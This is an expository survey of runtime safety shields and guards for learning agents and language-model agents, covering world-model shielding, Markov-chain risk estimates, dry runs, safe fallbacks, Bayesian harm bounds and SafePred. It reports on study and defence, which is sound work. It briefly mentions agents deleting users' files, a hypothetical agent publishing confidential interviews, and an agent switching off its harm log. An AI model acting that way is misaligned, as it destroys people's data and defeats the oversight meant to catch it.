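When no simulator exists, an agent can learn a *world model*, which predicts what an action will do to the environment. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) uses one for a method called *latent shielding*. As the agent gains experience, a neural network learns to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and to predict how the numbers change after each action. Another part of the network learns to predict which latent states are unsafe.

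To check an action, the shield uses the world model to generate up to 20 possible futures in which the agent keeps choosing actions roughly as it usually does. If too many of these futures contain a violation, the shield checks other actions until one passes. If none passes, it picks an action at random.

Latent shielding is not exact, because the world model can be wrong and a small sample can miss a harmful path. It estimates whether the agent will cause harm if it behaves as usual, whereas bounded-prescience shielding checks whether a safe way to continue exists. Latent shielding can therefore stop an agent that is heading toward harm, even if there is a safe way to continue that the agent probably wouldn't take.

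In one test, an agent had to reach targets on randomly generated maps without entering red squares. It entered 33.7 red squares per episode with no shield, 4.5 with latent shielding and none with the exact shield. But it earned about four times as much reward with latent shielding as with the exact shield.

In another test, a car had to stop close to the edge of a cliff, and its controls had a 50% chance of sticking at each step. The two shields did about equally well. The car fell 0.18 times per episode with latent shielding and 0.22 times with the exact shield, compared with 0.54 times with no shield.

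A bigger problem is that the world model has to learn to recognize harm from harm the agent has already caused. On the random maps, agents with latent shielding committed about 14,000 violations during training, compared with about 15,300 for agents with no shield. This would be unacceptable if each violation destroyed somebody's files. Agents with the exact shield committed none, because that shield could try the dangerous moves in the simulator.

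The latent shield looked only two steps ahead on the maps and six in the car. (Later work gives its horizon as 15, but that was the length of the imagined futures the agent practised in.) *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) extends the look-ahead to 30 steps. Its shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each. Because a learned model's errors build up with every step, the shield covers steps 16 to 30 with an estimate from a *safety critic*, a network that has learned how much risk usually follows from a given state.

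The shield allows an action only if enough of the 512 futures are safe. Let μ be the true probability that the agent stays safe throughout the horizon, and let Δ be the largest risk the designer will accept. The shield uses the share of safe futures as an estimate of μ. If the estimate is off by at most ε, a share of at least 1 − Δ + ε guarantees that μ is at least 1 − Δ. The experiments use Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09, so at least 99% of the futures, or 507 out of 512, must be safe.

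The estimate could still be off by more than ε through bad luck. To keep the chance of this below δ, the shield needs at least this many futures, m:

- with a perfect model, m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
- with a learned model, m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

For 512 futures and ε = 0.09, the first formula gives a failure chance of about 0.05%, and the second gives about 25%. The second formula also applies only if the model predicts each step to within ε/n, where n is the horizon. For 30 steps, the predicted probability of any event at the next step must be within 0.3 percentage points of the true one, whatever state the agent is in. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Training moves the world model towards that accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

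If the action fails the test, a second policy takes over that has learned only to avoid violations and ignores the score. The table shows total violations in five games over 10 million training steps.

| Game | No shield | With the shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
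| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

The shielded agent's best scores were about as good or better in every game. But the researchers trained each agent only once, so some differences could be due to chance. In Enduro, a racing game, two agents with no world model or shield crashed fewer times than the shielded one.

### The chance of harm within k steps

A check can estimate the probability of harm by sampling futures, or calculate it exactly if the model has few enough states. The simplest model for this is a *Markov chain*, which lists the states and the probability of moving from each one to any other. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there.

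Let pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching a harmful state within k steps, starting from state s. It is 1 if s is already harmful. If s isn't harmful, p₀(s) is 0, and for larger k:

pₖ(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × pₖ₋₁(s′)

The sum covers every possible next state s′. The risk over k steps is the average of the risks over k − 1 steps from each of these states, weighted by how likely the agent is to go there next.

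Suppose an operator has watched the disk-cleaning agent at work many times. The thesis is "secure" if it is on disk and backed up, "exposed" if it is on disk with no backup, and "lost" if no copy remains. (To keep the example small, it leaves out the case where only the backup is left.) At each step, the agent has these habits:

| From | To secure | To exposed | To lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
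| Exposed | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Within one step, the risk is 0 if the thesis starts secure and 0.2 if it starts exposed. Within two steps, the risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 if it starts secure and 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24 if it starts exposed. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Steps ahead | Risk if secure | Risk if exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 24% |
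| 3 | 4.2% | 26% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 18.5% | 37.1% |

Each extra step takes one more pass through the list of transitions, so the work grows linearly with k, whereas it grows exponentially when a check tries every path. A large number of states again makes the check difficult.

The table also shows that a risk limit means little without a horizon. A guard that stops the agent when the risk exceeds 5% will let it continue from "secure" with k = 3 but stop it with k = 4, though the agent behaves the same way in both cases. Over 100 steps, the risk is about 90%. In the long run it approaches 100%, because the agent keeps exposing the thesis and each exposure carries some risk, so a guard with no limit on k would never let this agent start.

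### Shields that compare risks

A Markov chain describes what an agent tends to do. To compare the agent's options, a shield needs a *Markov decision process*, which gives separate transition probabilities for each action. The recursion is the same, except that it uses the lowest-risk action at each later state.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use this calculation to decide which actions to block. Let v(a) be the risk after action a, and let v* be the risk after the safest available action. The shield allows a if:

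δ × v(a) ≤ v*

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. This δ is unrelated to the one in the sampling formulas. The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and all actions when δ = 0. Suppose δ = 0.5 and three actions carry risks of 2%, 3% and 20%. The limit is twice the lowest risk, or 4%, so the shield allows the first two and blocks the third.

Because the limit is relative, at least one action is always available, even when every action is dangerous. But the limit rises with the danger. If the safest action has a 40% risk, the same shield allows actions with risks of up to 80%. If one action is completely safe, the shield blocks every action with any risk, unless δ is 0. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative with a fixed limit, which falls back on the safest action when no action meets it.

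Both versions assume that the agent will make the safest choices later, so an action can pass the test even if careless behaviour afterwards would make it disastrous. Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter shield that assumes the worst choices instead, but it may block so many actions that the agent can't do its job, or even leave it with no permitted action.

They tested their shield on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They estimated how the ghosts tend to move by observing them in small mazes. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, partly because the long-run chance of being caught is often 100% and partly because errors in the estimated ghost behaviour add up over time. They left the dots out of the model because dots affect the score but not the danger, which reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

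The shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% with one ghost in a small maze, and from 1% to 7% with three ghosts in a larger maze. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent never won, though it scored much higher with the shield. Several ghosts can surround the player, and a ten-step horizon is too short to prevent that.

The shield calculated the risks for every relevant state before the game began, which took almost six hours for the largest maze. *Online shielding* calculates them during the game, and only for the states that the agent might soon reach. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake along corridors and must keep it from hitting itself or the other snake. The player decides only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each turn at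 the next crossing, allowing for everything the other snake might do in the meantime.

Every calculation took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps. With 20 steps, the slowest took about three seconds, and with nearly 30, the slowest took minutes. A simple learning agent won 96 out of 100 games with a 15-step shield, compared with 54 for an agent that had trained and played without one.

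Online shielding suits agents that have time between decisions or can safely wait. The shield's calculation has no guaranteed maximum time, so an agent could reach its next decision before the answer is ready. An agent working on a computer can often wait, but the shield would still need the probability of each outcome for every command.

The Snake experiments also revealed a drawback of training an agent with a shield. In one set of 1,000 games played without a shield, an agent that had trained without one won 870, and an agent that had trained with one won only 698. Penalising the agent in training for each action that the shield blocked raised this to 776 at best. When all the agents played with a shield, they won between 906 and 925 games. An agent that has never experienced the consequences of a dangerous move may not learn to avoid it, so an agent trained with a shield should probably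 be deployed with one too.

### Learning the chain from an agent's own record

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, apply a Markov chain to agents built on language models. Their system, originally named Pro2Guard, learns the chain by watching the agent. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The system works as follows:

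1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of these facts is a state.
2. The robot carries out the task many times, and the system counts how often it moves from each state to each other state. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and it turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 17%.
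3. The system adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. If a state has 30 recorded exits and four possible next states, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%, instead of zero.
4. While the robot works, the system looks up the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold θ, the system intervenes.

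With θ = 0.9, the system intervenes when the estimated risk exceeds 10%. It can stop the agent, or add a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent reconsider. The estimate normally covers the rest of the task, but the system can also limit it to a fixed number of steps. Unlike the disk-cleaning agent's risk, this risk doesn't have to approach certainty, because the robot may finish its task before anything goes wrong.

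Wang and Wei tested the system on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent did something unsafe and the share it completed.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
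| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all the unsafe behaviour, but the agent completed less than a fifth as many tasks as it did with no guard. Warning the agent seems a better compromise, since it removed about two-thirds of the unsafe behaviour and the agent still completed four-fifths as many tasks. But an agent can ignore a warning, so this version offers no guarantee. Looking up a stored probability took less than 50 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a language model needs to choose an action.

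The second set of tests measured how early ProbGuard could predict a collision or a broken traffic law in Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't contain a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a violation, ProbGuard always gave a warning beforehand, by as much as 38.7 seconds. But that figure comes from θ = 0.7, where ProbGuard also raised a false alarm in 100% of the safe cases, so its alarms didn't distinguish unsafe cases from safe ones. At θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%.

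The warning times at θ = 0.3 are the ones that matter, because that threshold produced no false alarms. They ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds. The warning time was 12.6 seconds, plenty of time to brake, in one of the two collision scenarios and a third of a second in the other.

Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 recorded runs. They calculated that a statistical guarantee would need at least 185 runs for driving and between 530 and 100,000 for household tasks. That would guarantee only that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. When θ = 0.9, an error of 10 points is as large as the entire permitted risk. For driving, they also didn't add one to each count, because doing so would have required far too many runs. The chain therefore gives zero probability to anything that didn't happen in the recordings.

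The choice of facts can matter as much as the amount of data. In the stove example, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for the full time limit. A robot that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so the chain assigns both the same risk. The designer could fix this by adding a fact such as "away for more than five minutes", but first has to notice that it is missing.

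The chain also describes the behavior of only one agent. If the operator switches language models or gives the agent a new kind of task, the old counts may be misleading, and the system doesn't update them while the agent works.

### Dry runs in a copy of the environment

A *dry run* executes the agent's real action in a copy of the environment, usually an isolated one known as a sandbox, and then checks what happened to the copy. For an agent on a computer, this is the closest equivalent to running an Atari game forward. (Many command-line tools have a "dry run" option too, but it usually just lists the changes that the tool expects to make.)

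Running the command on a copy of the files fills in its placeholders and follows its links, so nobody has to describe what the action does. In the Gemini CLI accident, a dry run of the whole plan would have reduced the many files in the copy to one. A guard with a don't-disturb rule for existing files could have caught this just by comparing the copy's contents before and after the run.

The copy has to match the original in every way that affects the command. In the Mythic Society accident, the placeholder for the cache folder's name was empty. If the sandbox had supplied the correct name, the command would have cleared a cache in the dry run and then deleted the file system on the real machine. A test folder filled with sample files would be just as misleading if the real folder contained links to live files.

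Dry runs work best for checking a plan that is already written, because searching through alternatives means restoring the copy repeatedly. With 18 possible commands that take one second each, trying every sequence of three would take more than an hour and a half.

Many agents choose each command after reading the result of the last one, rather than writing a full plan first. The guard can run the agent in the copy for a few steps, but a language model may make different choices the second time. If an agent causes harm in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 dry runs will all be harmless.

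The original can also change between the dry run and the real run, such as when a colleague saves a new file in a folder the agent is about to delete. For files and databases, a guard can sometimes avoid this problem by locking the original during the dry run, or by keeping the tested copy and discarding the original.

Neither solution works for anything outside the agent's own machine. A guard can't copy a bank, another company's server or the person who will read an email. If the sandbox is connected to the internet, the dry run will actually send the email. If it isn't, the command will fail, or the guard will have to supply a made-up reply, and someone will have to predict the real one.

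## What the guarantee assumes about the horizon, the model and the world

A dry run with made-up replies is only as good as the replies, and every other check has similar limits. Even a sound check can miss harm if the model is wrong, the world changes after the check, or the harm lies beyond the horizon or outside what the safety rule covers.

### Harm just past the horizon

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent again starts with the thesis on disk and backed up, but a scheduled job will erase the backup drive at step 3, and the agent can't cancel it. The agent proposes to delete the thesis at step 1 and then wait.

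| Step | What happens | Thesis on disk | Backed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent deletes the thesis | No | Yes |
| 2 | The agent waits | No | Yes |
| 3 | The job erases the drive | No | No |

If the deletion counts as the first step, a check with k = 2 passes it, because a backup still exists after step 2. A check with k = 3 catches the loss. Repeating the shorter check before step 2 doesn't help. It now covers step 3 and raises an alarm, but the agent is already in a dead end. (Planning researchers usually define a dead end as a state from which the agent can't reach its goal. In the tests below, an agent that crashes can't reach its goal either, so the two meanings mostly coincide.)

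Setting k = 3 solves this case, but the check would still miss a job at step 4. A horizon as long as the completeness threshold would be enough, but is often too long to search.

*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method with limited look-ahead can be safe everywhere. For example, an agent on a one-way road might reach a fork where one branch leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and be able to examine only k states before choosing. If the first k + 1 states of the two branches look identical, the agent cannot tell them apart. Whichever branch it picks, that branch is the dead end in some version of the road. A guarantee therefore needs some additional fact about the world.

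### Ending every path at a safe fallback

The usual remedy is to require every checked path to end in a state with a known safe fallback, which is a way of behaving that avoids harm indefinitely. For example, a car that has stopped in a safe place can stay there.

Let S be the set of states from which the fallback works. Control engineers call S *invariant* if the fallback, once started in S, never leaves it. The guard starts in S, or with a harmless path that leads there, and then does the following at every step:

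1. It predicts the state that the agent's proposed action would lead to.
2. It looks for a harmless path of at most k steps from that state into S.
3. If it finds one, it allows the action and stores the path as its new backup plan.
4. If it doesn't, it blocks the action and takes the next step of the backup plan it already has. Once that plan has reached S, it uses the fallback.

A proof by induction shows why this protects the agent indefinitely. Suppose that, before some step, the current state is harmless and the guard has a working backup plan. If the guard allows the proposed action, the next state is harmless and the guard has a new plan. If it blocks the action, it takes the first step of the old plan. The next state is then harmless because every state in that plan is, and the rest of the plan still leads to S. Either way, both conditions hold again before the next step. Since they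 hold at the start, they always hold, even though the guard checks at most k steps past the proposed action.

In the example, S contains every state with the thesis on disk. If the agent does nothing, the original will survive when the job erases the drive. A state with only the backup doesn't belong in S until the job has run. Once the agent has deleted the thesis, no path leads back to S, so the guard blocks the deletion at step 1 even with k = 1. After the job has run, the agent can mount the drive, archive the thesis again and delete the original.

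The horizon now determines how far the agent can stray from a safe state, and safety depends on S, so mistakes in S are serious. If the designer forgot the job and included every state with a backup in S, the deletion would lead straight into S. The guard would then stop searching and allow the deletion, even with k = 50. For this reason, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, makes the guarantee conditional on S being invariant. It adds that S can be small and simple, because the search finds routes to it from a much larger region.

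Cserna and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks. In the first, a vehicle has to steer round obstacles, and its speed in each direction can change by only one unit per step. The safe states are those in which it has stopped. A simple version of their method looks for a way to stop within k steps, so it never lets the vehicle go too fast to stop in that time. A longer horizon lets the vehicle drive faster.

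In the second task, an agent crosses a grid full of moving obstacles, and the safe states are bunkers that the obstacles can't enter. A standard planner often crashed in both tasks, even when it could examine 1,000 states before each decision. Checking whether any of the states it examined were safe helped, but not reliably. The best method, SafeRTS, divides its time between looking for a good route and trying to prove that the most promising state leads to safety. It never failed in either task, but its safety guarantee covers only the first, because some runs on the grid began in unsafe places.

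Finding a path to S can require a large search. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids this by simulating a single backup policy, such as braking hard. Checking N steps ahead then takes only about N simulated steps. But a poor backup policy may fail to recover from states that a better one could handle, so the guard blocks more actions than necessary.

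Bastani also points out that the check can safely stop when it runs out of time and report that the state isn't recoverable, so the backup policy takes over. Handling a solver's "unknown" result this way is better than letting the agent proceed, and it still leaves the agent with a safe action.

For an agent on a computer, the obvious fallback is to stop and ask a person, but this works only if stopping is safe. In the Mythic Society accident, files kept disappearing while the deletion ran in the background, so waiting made the damage worse. An agent that stops halfway through updating a database could also leave it unusable. The designer has to work out at which intermediate states the agent can safely stop.

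### Events that could happen at any time

Unlike the scheduled job, many outside events happen at unknown times. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) call a state safe if no sequence of outside events could turn it into a dead end. The agent may pass through unsafe states only while following a *robust plan*, which works whatever events occur along the way and ends in another safe state.

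Checking every combination of events would take too long, so as the method goes through the plan, it keeps one list of facts that events might have made true and another of facts they might have made false. It treats an event as possible if its preconditions might hold, but an action as possible only if its preconditions certainly hold. The method may reject some plans that would have worked, but it never accepts one that an event in the model could disrupt.

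If the job might erase the drive at any moment, this method never allows the agent to delete the thesis. This is reasonable, because a copy on that drive would not be a reliable backup.

Chrpa and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an underwater vehicle collects samples while avoiding ships. In the other, an agent crosses platforms that shrink and disappear. Each task had six problems, and the table shows the range of successes per 100 runs.

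| Method | Underwater vehicle | Shrinking platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 49–98 | 1–24 |
| Replan after every event | 47–93 | 0–15 |
| Head for a safe state when danger is close | 80–100 | 83–100 |
| Follow robust plans between safe states | 100 | 100 |

Replanning after every event did badly because a new plan is no use to an agent that is already in a dead end.

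The method depends on safe states being close together. An agent with a robust plan can cross two shrinking platforms in a row, but not three, because the third could vanish as it arrives. A more flexible agent could wait on the first platform and step back if necessary. This method would instead leave the agent waiting somewhere safe, possibly forever. The researchers also had to specify the safe states and every possible event in advance.

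### Errors that build up with each step

A longer horizon also gives the model more chances to be wrong. If it predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, and errors are independent, the chance that it predicts all k steps correctly is 0.95ᵏ. This is about 0.77 for five steps and 0.60 for ten. To predict all ten steps correctly 95% of the time, it would need to predict each step correctly about 99.5% of the time.

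Real errors are seldom independent. One wrong prediction can make the next more likely to be wrong, because the model then starts from a state that doesn't exist. But some errors don't matter. A model that gets a file's timestamp wrong can still predict correctly that the file will be deleted. Systematic errors are worse, since a model that never follows links will miss the same harm every time, however often the guard repeats the check. Researchers therefore have to measure the actual loss of accuracy, as they have done for language models.

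One remedy is to check against a range of possible states. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a *predictive safety filter*, which changes an agent's proposed action as little as possible while keeping a path to S. When the model is uncertain, the filter surrounds the predicted path with a tube that should contain the real path with a chosen probability. The tube grows wider with each step, and the whole tube must avoid harm and end inside S. Wabersich and Zeilinger illustrated the filter on a simulated pendulum.

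If the horizon is too short, the filter may not find a way back to S in time, but if it is too long, the tube may become so wide that no path fits, even though a safe one exists. Bastani makes a similar point about proofs that use approximate models of motion, where accumulated error can make the proof fail even though the system is safe.

Small risks also accumulate if the guard accepts them at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield that allows an action if the backup policy will recover with high probability. If each step carried an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps would be 63%. A designer can limit the total risk by setting an overall risk budget and giving each later step a smaller share.

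### Bounding harm when nobody knows the right model

All these methods need either a correct model or a reliable measure of its errors. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit the risk when neither is available. Its guard uses many possible models, called theories, and gives each a weight. The weight starts as a *prior*, how plausible the theory seemed before any data came in, and rises or falls with how well the theory predicts what happens. The weights always add up to 1.

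Suppose a guard has three theories about the backup drive:

| Theory | Current weight | Chance of harm if the agent deletes the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing will erase the drive | 90% | 1% |
| A job sometimes erases the drive | 8% | 60% |
| The drive is already faulty | 2% | 100% |

The weighted average risk is 7.7%, so a guard that applied a 10% limit to the average would allow the deletion. But if the second theory is true, the risk is 60%. Bengio and colleagues' guard instead uses the highest risk under any theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps the first two theories and drops the third. The highest risk under the remaining two is 60%, so the guard blocks the deletion.

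The guarantee takes this form. Choose a small probability of failure, δ, and set α below δ times the prior of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the theories kept

This holds at every step and for every action the guard checks. An unlucky run of data can make the true theory look less plausible, but the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that far, its weight stays above α, so the guard keeps the theory and the highest estimate can't be lower than the true one.

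The bound doesn't require independent data, which matters because an agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data, but it applies only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't specify how many.

The main bound depends on several assumptions:

- The true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero.
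- Each theory gives a probability of harm, so someone must have specified what counts as harm, or supplied data about it.
- The guard can calculate the weights accurately and find the most pessimistic theory in time.

The condition on α also makes the guard very cautious. If the true theory had a prior of one in a thousand and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005, so the guard has to account for theories with almost no support. The designer also can't be sure that α is small enough, because they don't know which theory is true.

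Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown rewards. If a reward exceeds a certain level, an explosion kills the agent and ends the game. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each guard. With α close to 0, the guard rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guard rarely intervened and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like a guard that used the weighted average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

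So the experiment doesn't show a practical advantage over simple averaging. It does show why a risk limit per action can be misleading. Even a guard given the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was 10%, because an agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 turns would have a 93% chance of dying.

A brief search found no later experiment with this bound, but theoretical work has continued. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar guard for advanced AI agents, which would block any action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guard that compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it.

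### Changes between the check and the action

Like a dry run, any check can go out of date before the agent acts. If a guard approves a ten-step plan all at once, the last step may run long after the guard looked at the relevant files.

The simplest remedy is for the guard to observe the current state before each step and re-check the rest of the plan from there. This also limits the build-up of model errors, because every check starts from a fresh observation. Some one-step checks already use a fresh observation each time. *OSGuard* (2026), for instance, describes a check for agents that operate a computer through its screen, in which every proposed action is compared with the current state of the interface.

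Checking again shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Closing it requires a lock, as with dry runs, or a conditional action, such as deleting a record only if its version number hasn't changed.

An outside change can also undermine the induction argument for safe fallbacks. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) considers unexpected disturbances that push a system into a state where the safety filter can't find an acceptable plan. It adds a way to recover from such states, but the system may already have broken a safety limit before it recovers.

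*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks irreversible actions most carefully. A simulated rover repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an unstaffed base on the Moon, following plans from a language model. Two of its actions can't be undone: removing a module from a powered unit, which permanently damages the connector, and handing over cargo, which then locks in place.

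The guard records each fact as true, false or undecided. Only sensor readings and trusted information from before the mission can settle a fact, so the inventory records and the language model's claims have no effect. Before every action, the guard reads the equipment's status and then applies one of two rules:

- It allows a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false.
- It allows an irreversible action only if it knows that every precondition is true.

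If an irreversible action has undecided preconditions, the guard computes the quickest set of measurements that would settle them. If no measurements can settle them in time, it stops and reports the action it can't allow.

Huang and colleagues prove that an irreversible action runs only when its preconditions really are true, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the records are. The proof shows by induction that every fact the guard treats as settled is correct. It needs these assumptions:

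- The trusted information is correct at the start.
- Each action changes only the facts in its description, and taking a measurement changes nothing.
- A reversible action with a false precondition aborts without changing anything.
- Outside events can change only certain listed facts, all of which the guard reads before every action.
- Nothing changes between that reading and the start of the action.
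- Whenever a sensor gives a definite answer, the answer is right.

The fifth assumption is that nothing relevant changes between the check and the action. This may be realistic for circuit breakers on the Moon, but it is much less so for a folder that several people are editing.

The guard allowed no hazardous action in 21,000 simplified trials with perfect sensors, or in 58 runs of the full rover simulation. A more permissive rule, which allowed any action unless a precondition was known to be false, led to a hazardous action in about 7% of the simplified trials. In the full simulation, the guard held back all 23 irreversible actions that the rover tried to take with undecided preconditions. The language model proposed 19 of these in normal operation, and the researchers inserted the other four. Under the permissive rule, the rover carried out all 21 such actions that it attempted, and eight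 were hazardous.

The researchers also tested what happens when sensors are wrong. In the full simulation, 0.72% of sensor readings were incorrect. The simplified trials produced no hazardous actions with error rates of up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. Hazardous actions were rare because an error is dangerous only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action. But these trials treated errors as independent, whereas a shadow on the Moon could make several readings wrong at once.

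Most of the extra measurements before irreversible actions took less than six seconds, but they could still cause long delays. In one delivery, the rover had to put down its cargo before it could read a label, and the median time rose from about 7 minutes under the permissive rule to nearly 20. Requiring proof before every action, including reversible ones, was just as safe but slower overall.

The guard checks only the preconditions that someone has written down. In the disk-cleaning example, the only precondition for deleting the thesis is that it is on disk. The guard would confirm this and allow the deletion, even if no backup existed.

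### Harm that nobody specified

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent can also upload files. It posts the thesis on a public website, counts that copy as a backup and deletes the original. If the thesis contains confidential interviews, the agent has exposed the people in them. The rule forbids only states in which the thesis is gone and has no backup, so the check would allow this plan no matter how many steps it covered, even if the model predicted every step correctly.

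Safe fallbacks don't solve this problem either. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that shields with a backup policy need a description of the safe states in order to plan. If that description ignores confidentiality, the guard will treat a state where the interviews are public as a safe place to stop.

A guard can allow for some vagueness in the rule. Bengio and colleagues suggest writing the rule in ordinary language and weighting each plausible interpretation, as the guard does with theories about the world. If the rule says "don't lose or compromise the user's work", one interpretation might count publication as harm, and a cautious guard would then block the upload. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* takes a similar approach to ambiguity, but leaves people to decide what counts as harm. Neither proposal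 can protect against a harm that no interpretation includes.

Learning about harm from records raises a further problem. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system *records* harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. Their predictions differ only when the records fail, for example because the agent has switched off the log. With a small enough α, the guard would keep both theories until then. It could block the first attempt to tamper with the log, but only if tampering is also harmful under the theory about actual harm.

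## Language models as predictors of an action's consequences

Nobody has written an action model for the web. A button marked "Continue" may open the next page of a form, place an order or close an account, and the site's owner can change what it does overnight. A safety check can't look up the button's effects, and it usually can't test the button in a copy of the site. It can instead use a language model to predict the likely result, because language models have learned from a great deal of text how pages, menus and commands tend to behave.

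Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call such a predictor a text world model because it gives the next state as text, such as a new page, a command's output or another person's reply. If that text is a program or a set of PDDL actions, an ordinary simulator or planner can run it, and the methods of the earlier sections apply. Most guards for web and computer agents instead use free prose, which is easy for a language model to write but is not guaranteed to be complete or consistent.

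Predictors also differ in how much of the next state they describe. In simple text-based simulations, models that predict the whole state are right about 99% of the time for a single step. A web page is much longer, and a click usually changes only a few things, so many web predictors describe just the change. Li and colleagues report that these short descriptions work about as well as predicting the page's code one or two steps ahead, but get worse faster as the horizon grows.

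A guard that predicts an action's consequences also needs rules for deciding whether they are safe. For example, the prediction "the log folder will be empty" could describe routine housekeeping or the destruction of an audit trail.

### SafePred, step by step

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In its main example, an agent that has to get a Python project running changes the operating system's version of Python, when it should have created a separate environment for the project. The project now runs, so a check of the immediate result would find nothing wrong. But other software relied on the old version, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the operating system.

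Before the agent starts, a language model reads the operator's safety documents, extracts a list of policies and merges the duplicates. SafePred adds one general policy, which is that every action should serve the user's goal. The agent also writes a plan. At each step, the following happens:

1. The agent proposes one or more candidate actions.
2. A language model acting as the world model receives the candidate, a text version of the screen, the task, the policies, the plan and the most recent steps (up to seven in the experiments).
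3. It describes how the screen will change immediately after the action.
4. It describes the later effects in words, such as whether the action moves the task forward, creates an obstacle or does something irreversible.
5. It lists the policies that the action would violate and explains why. SafePred converts the violations into a risk score.
6. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent may act. If no candidate passes, the world model writes advice, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else.

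The agent gets a limited number of attempts, but the algorithm as printed doesn't specify what happens when they run out. What happens then matters as much as what happens when a solver returns "unknown".

Step 4 uses a verbal forecast, such as "this will make later audits impossible," instead of a multi-step rollout, in which the model would predict each screen from the previous one. Chen and colleagues avoid rollouts because errors accumulate and because an attacker or an outside event can change the environment at any point. However, the forecast has no definite horizon because it skips the intermediate screens, so SafePred can't guarantee that an action is safe for even one step.

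In one test, the agent was about to run a script that needed administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" as a placeholder, which could end up in a log or a saved script. After this warning, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for the user.

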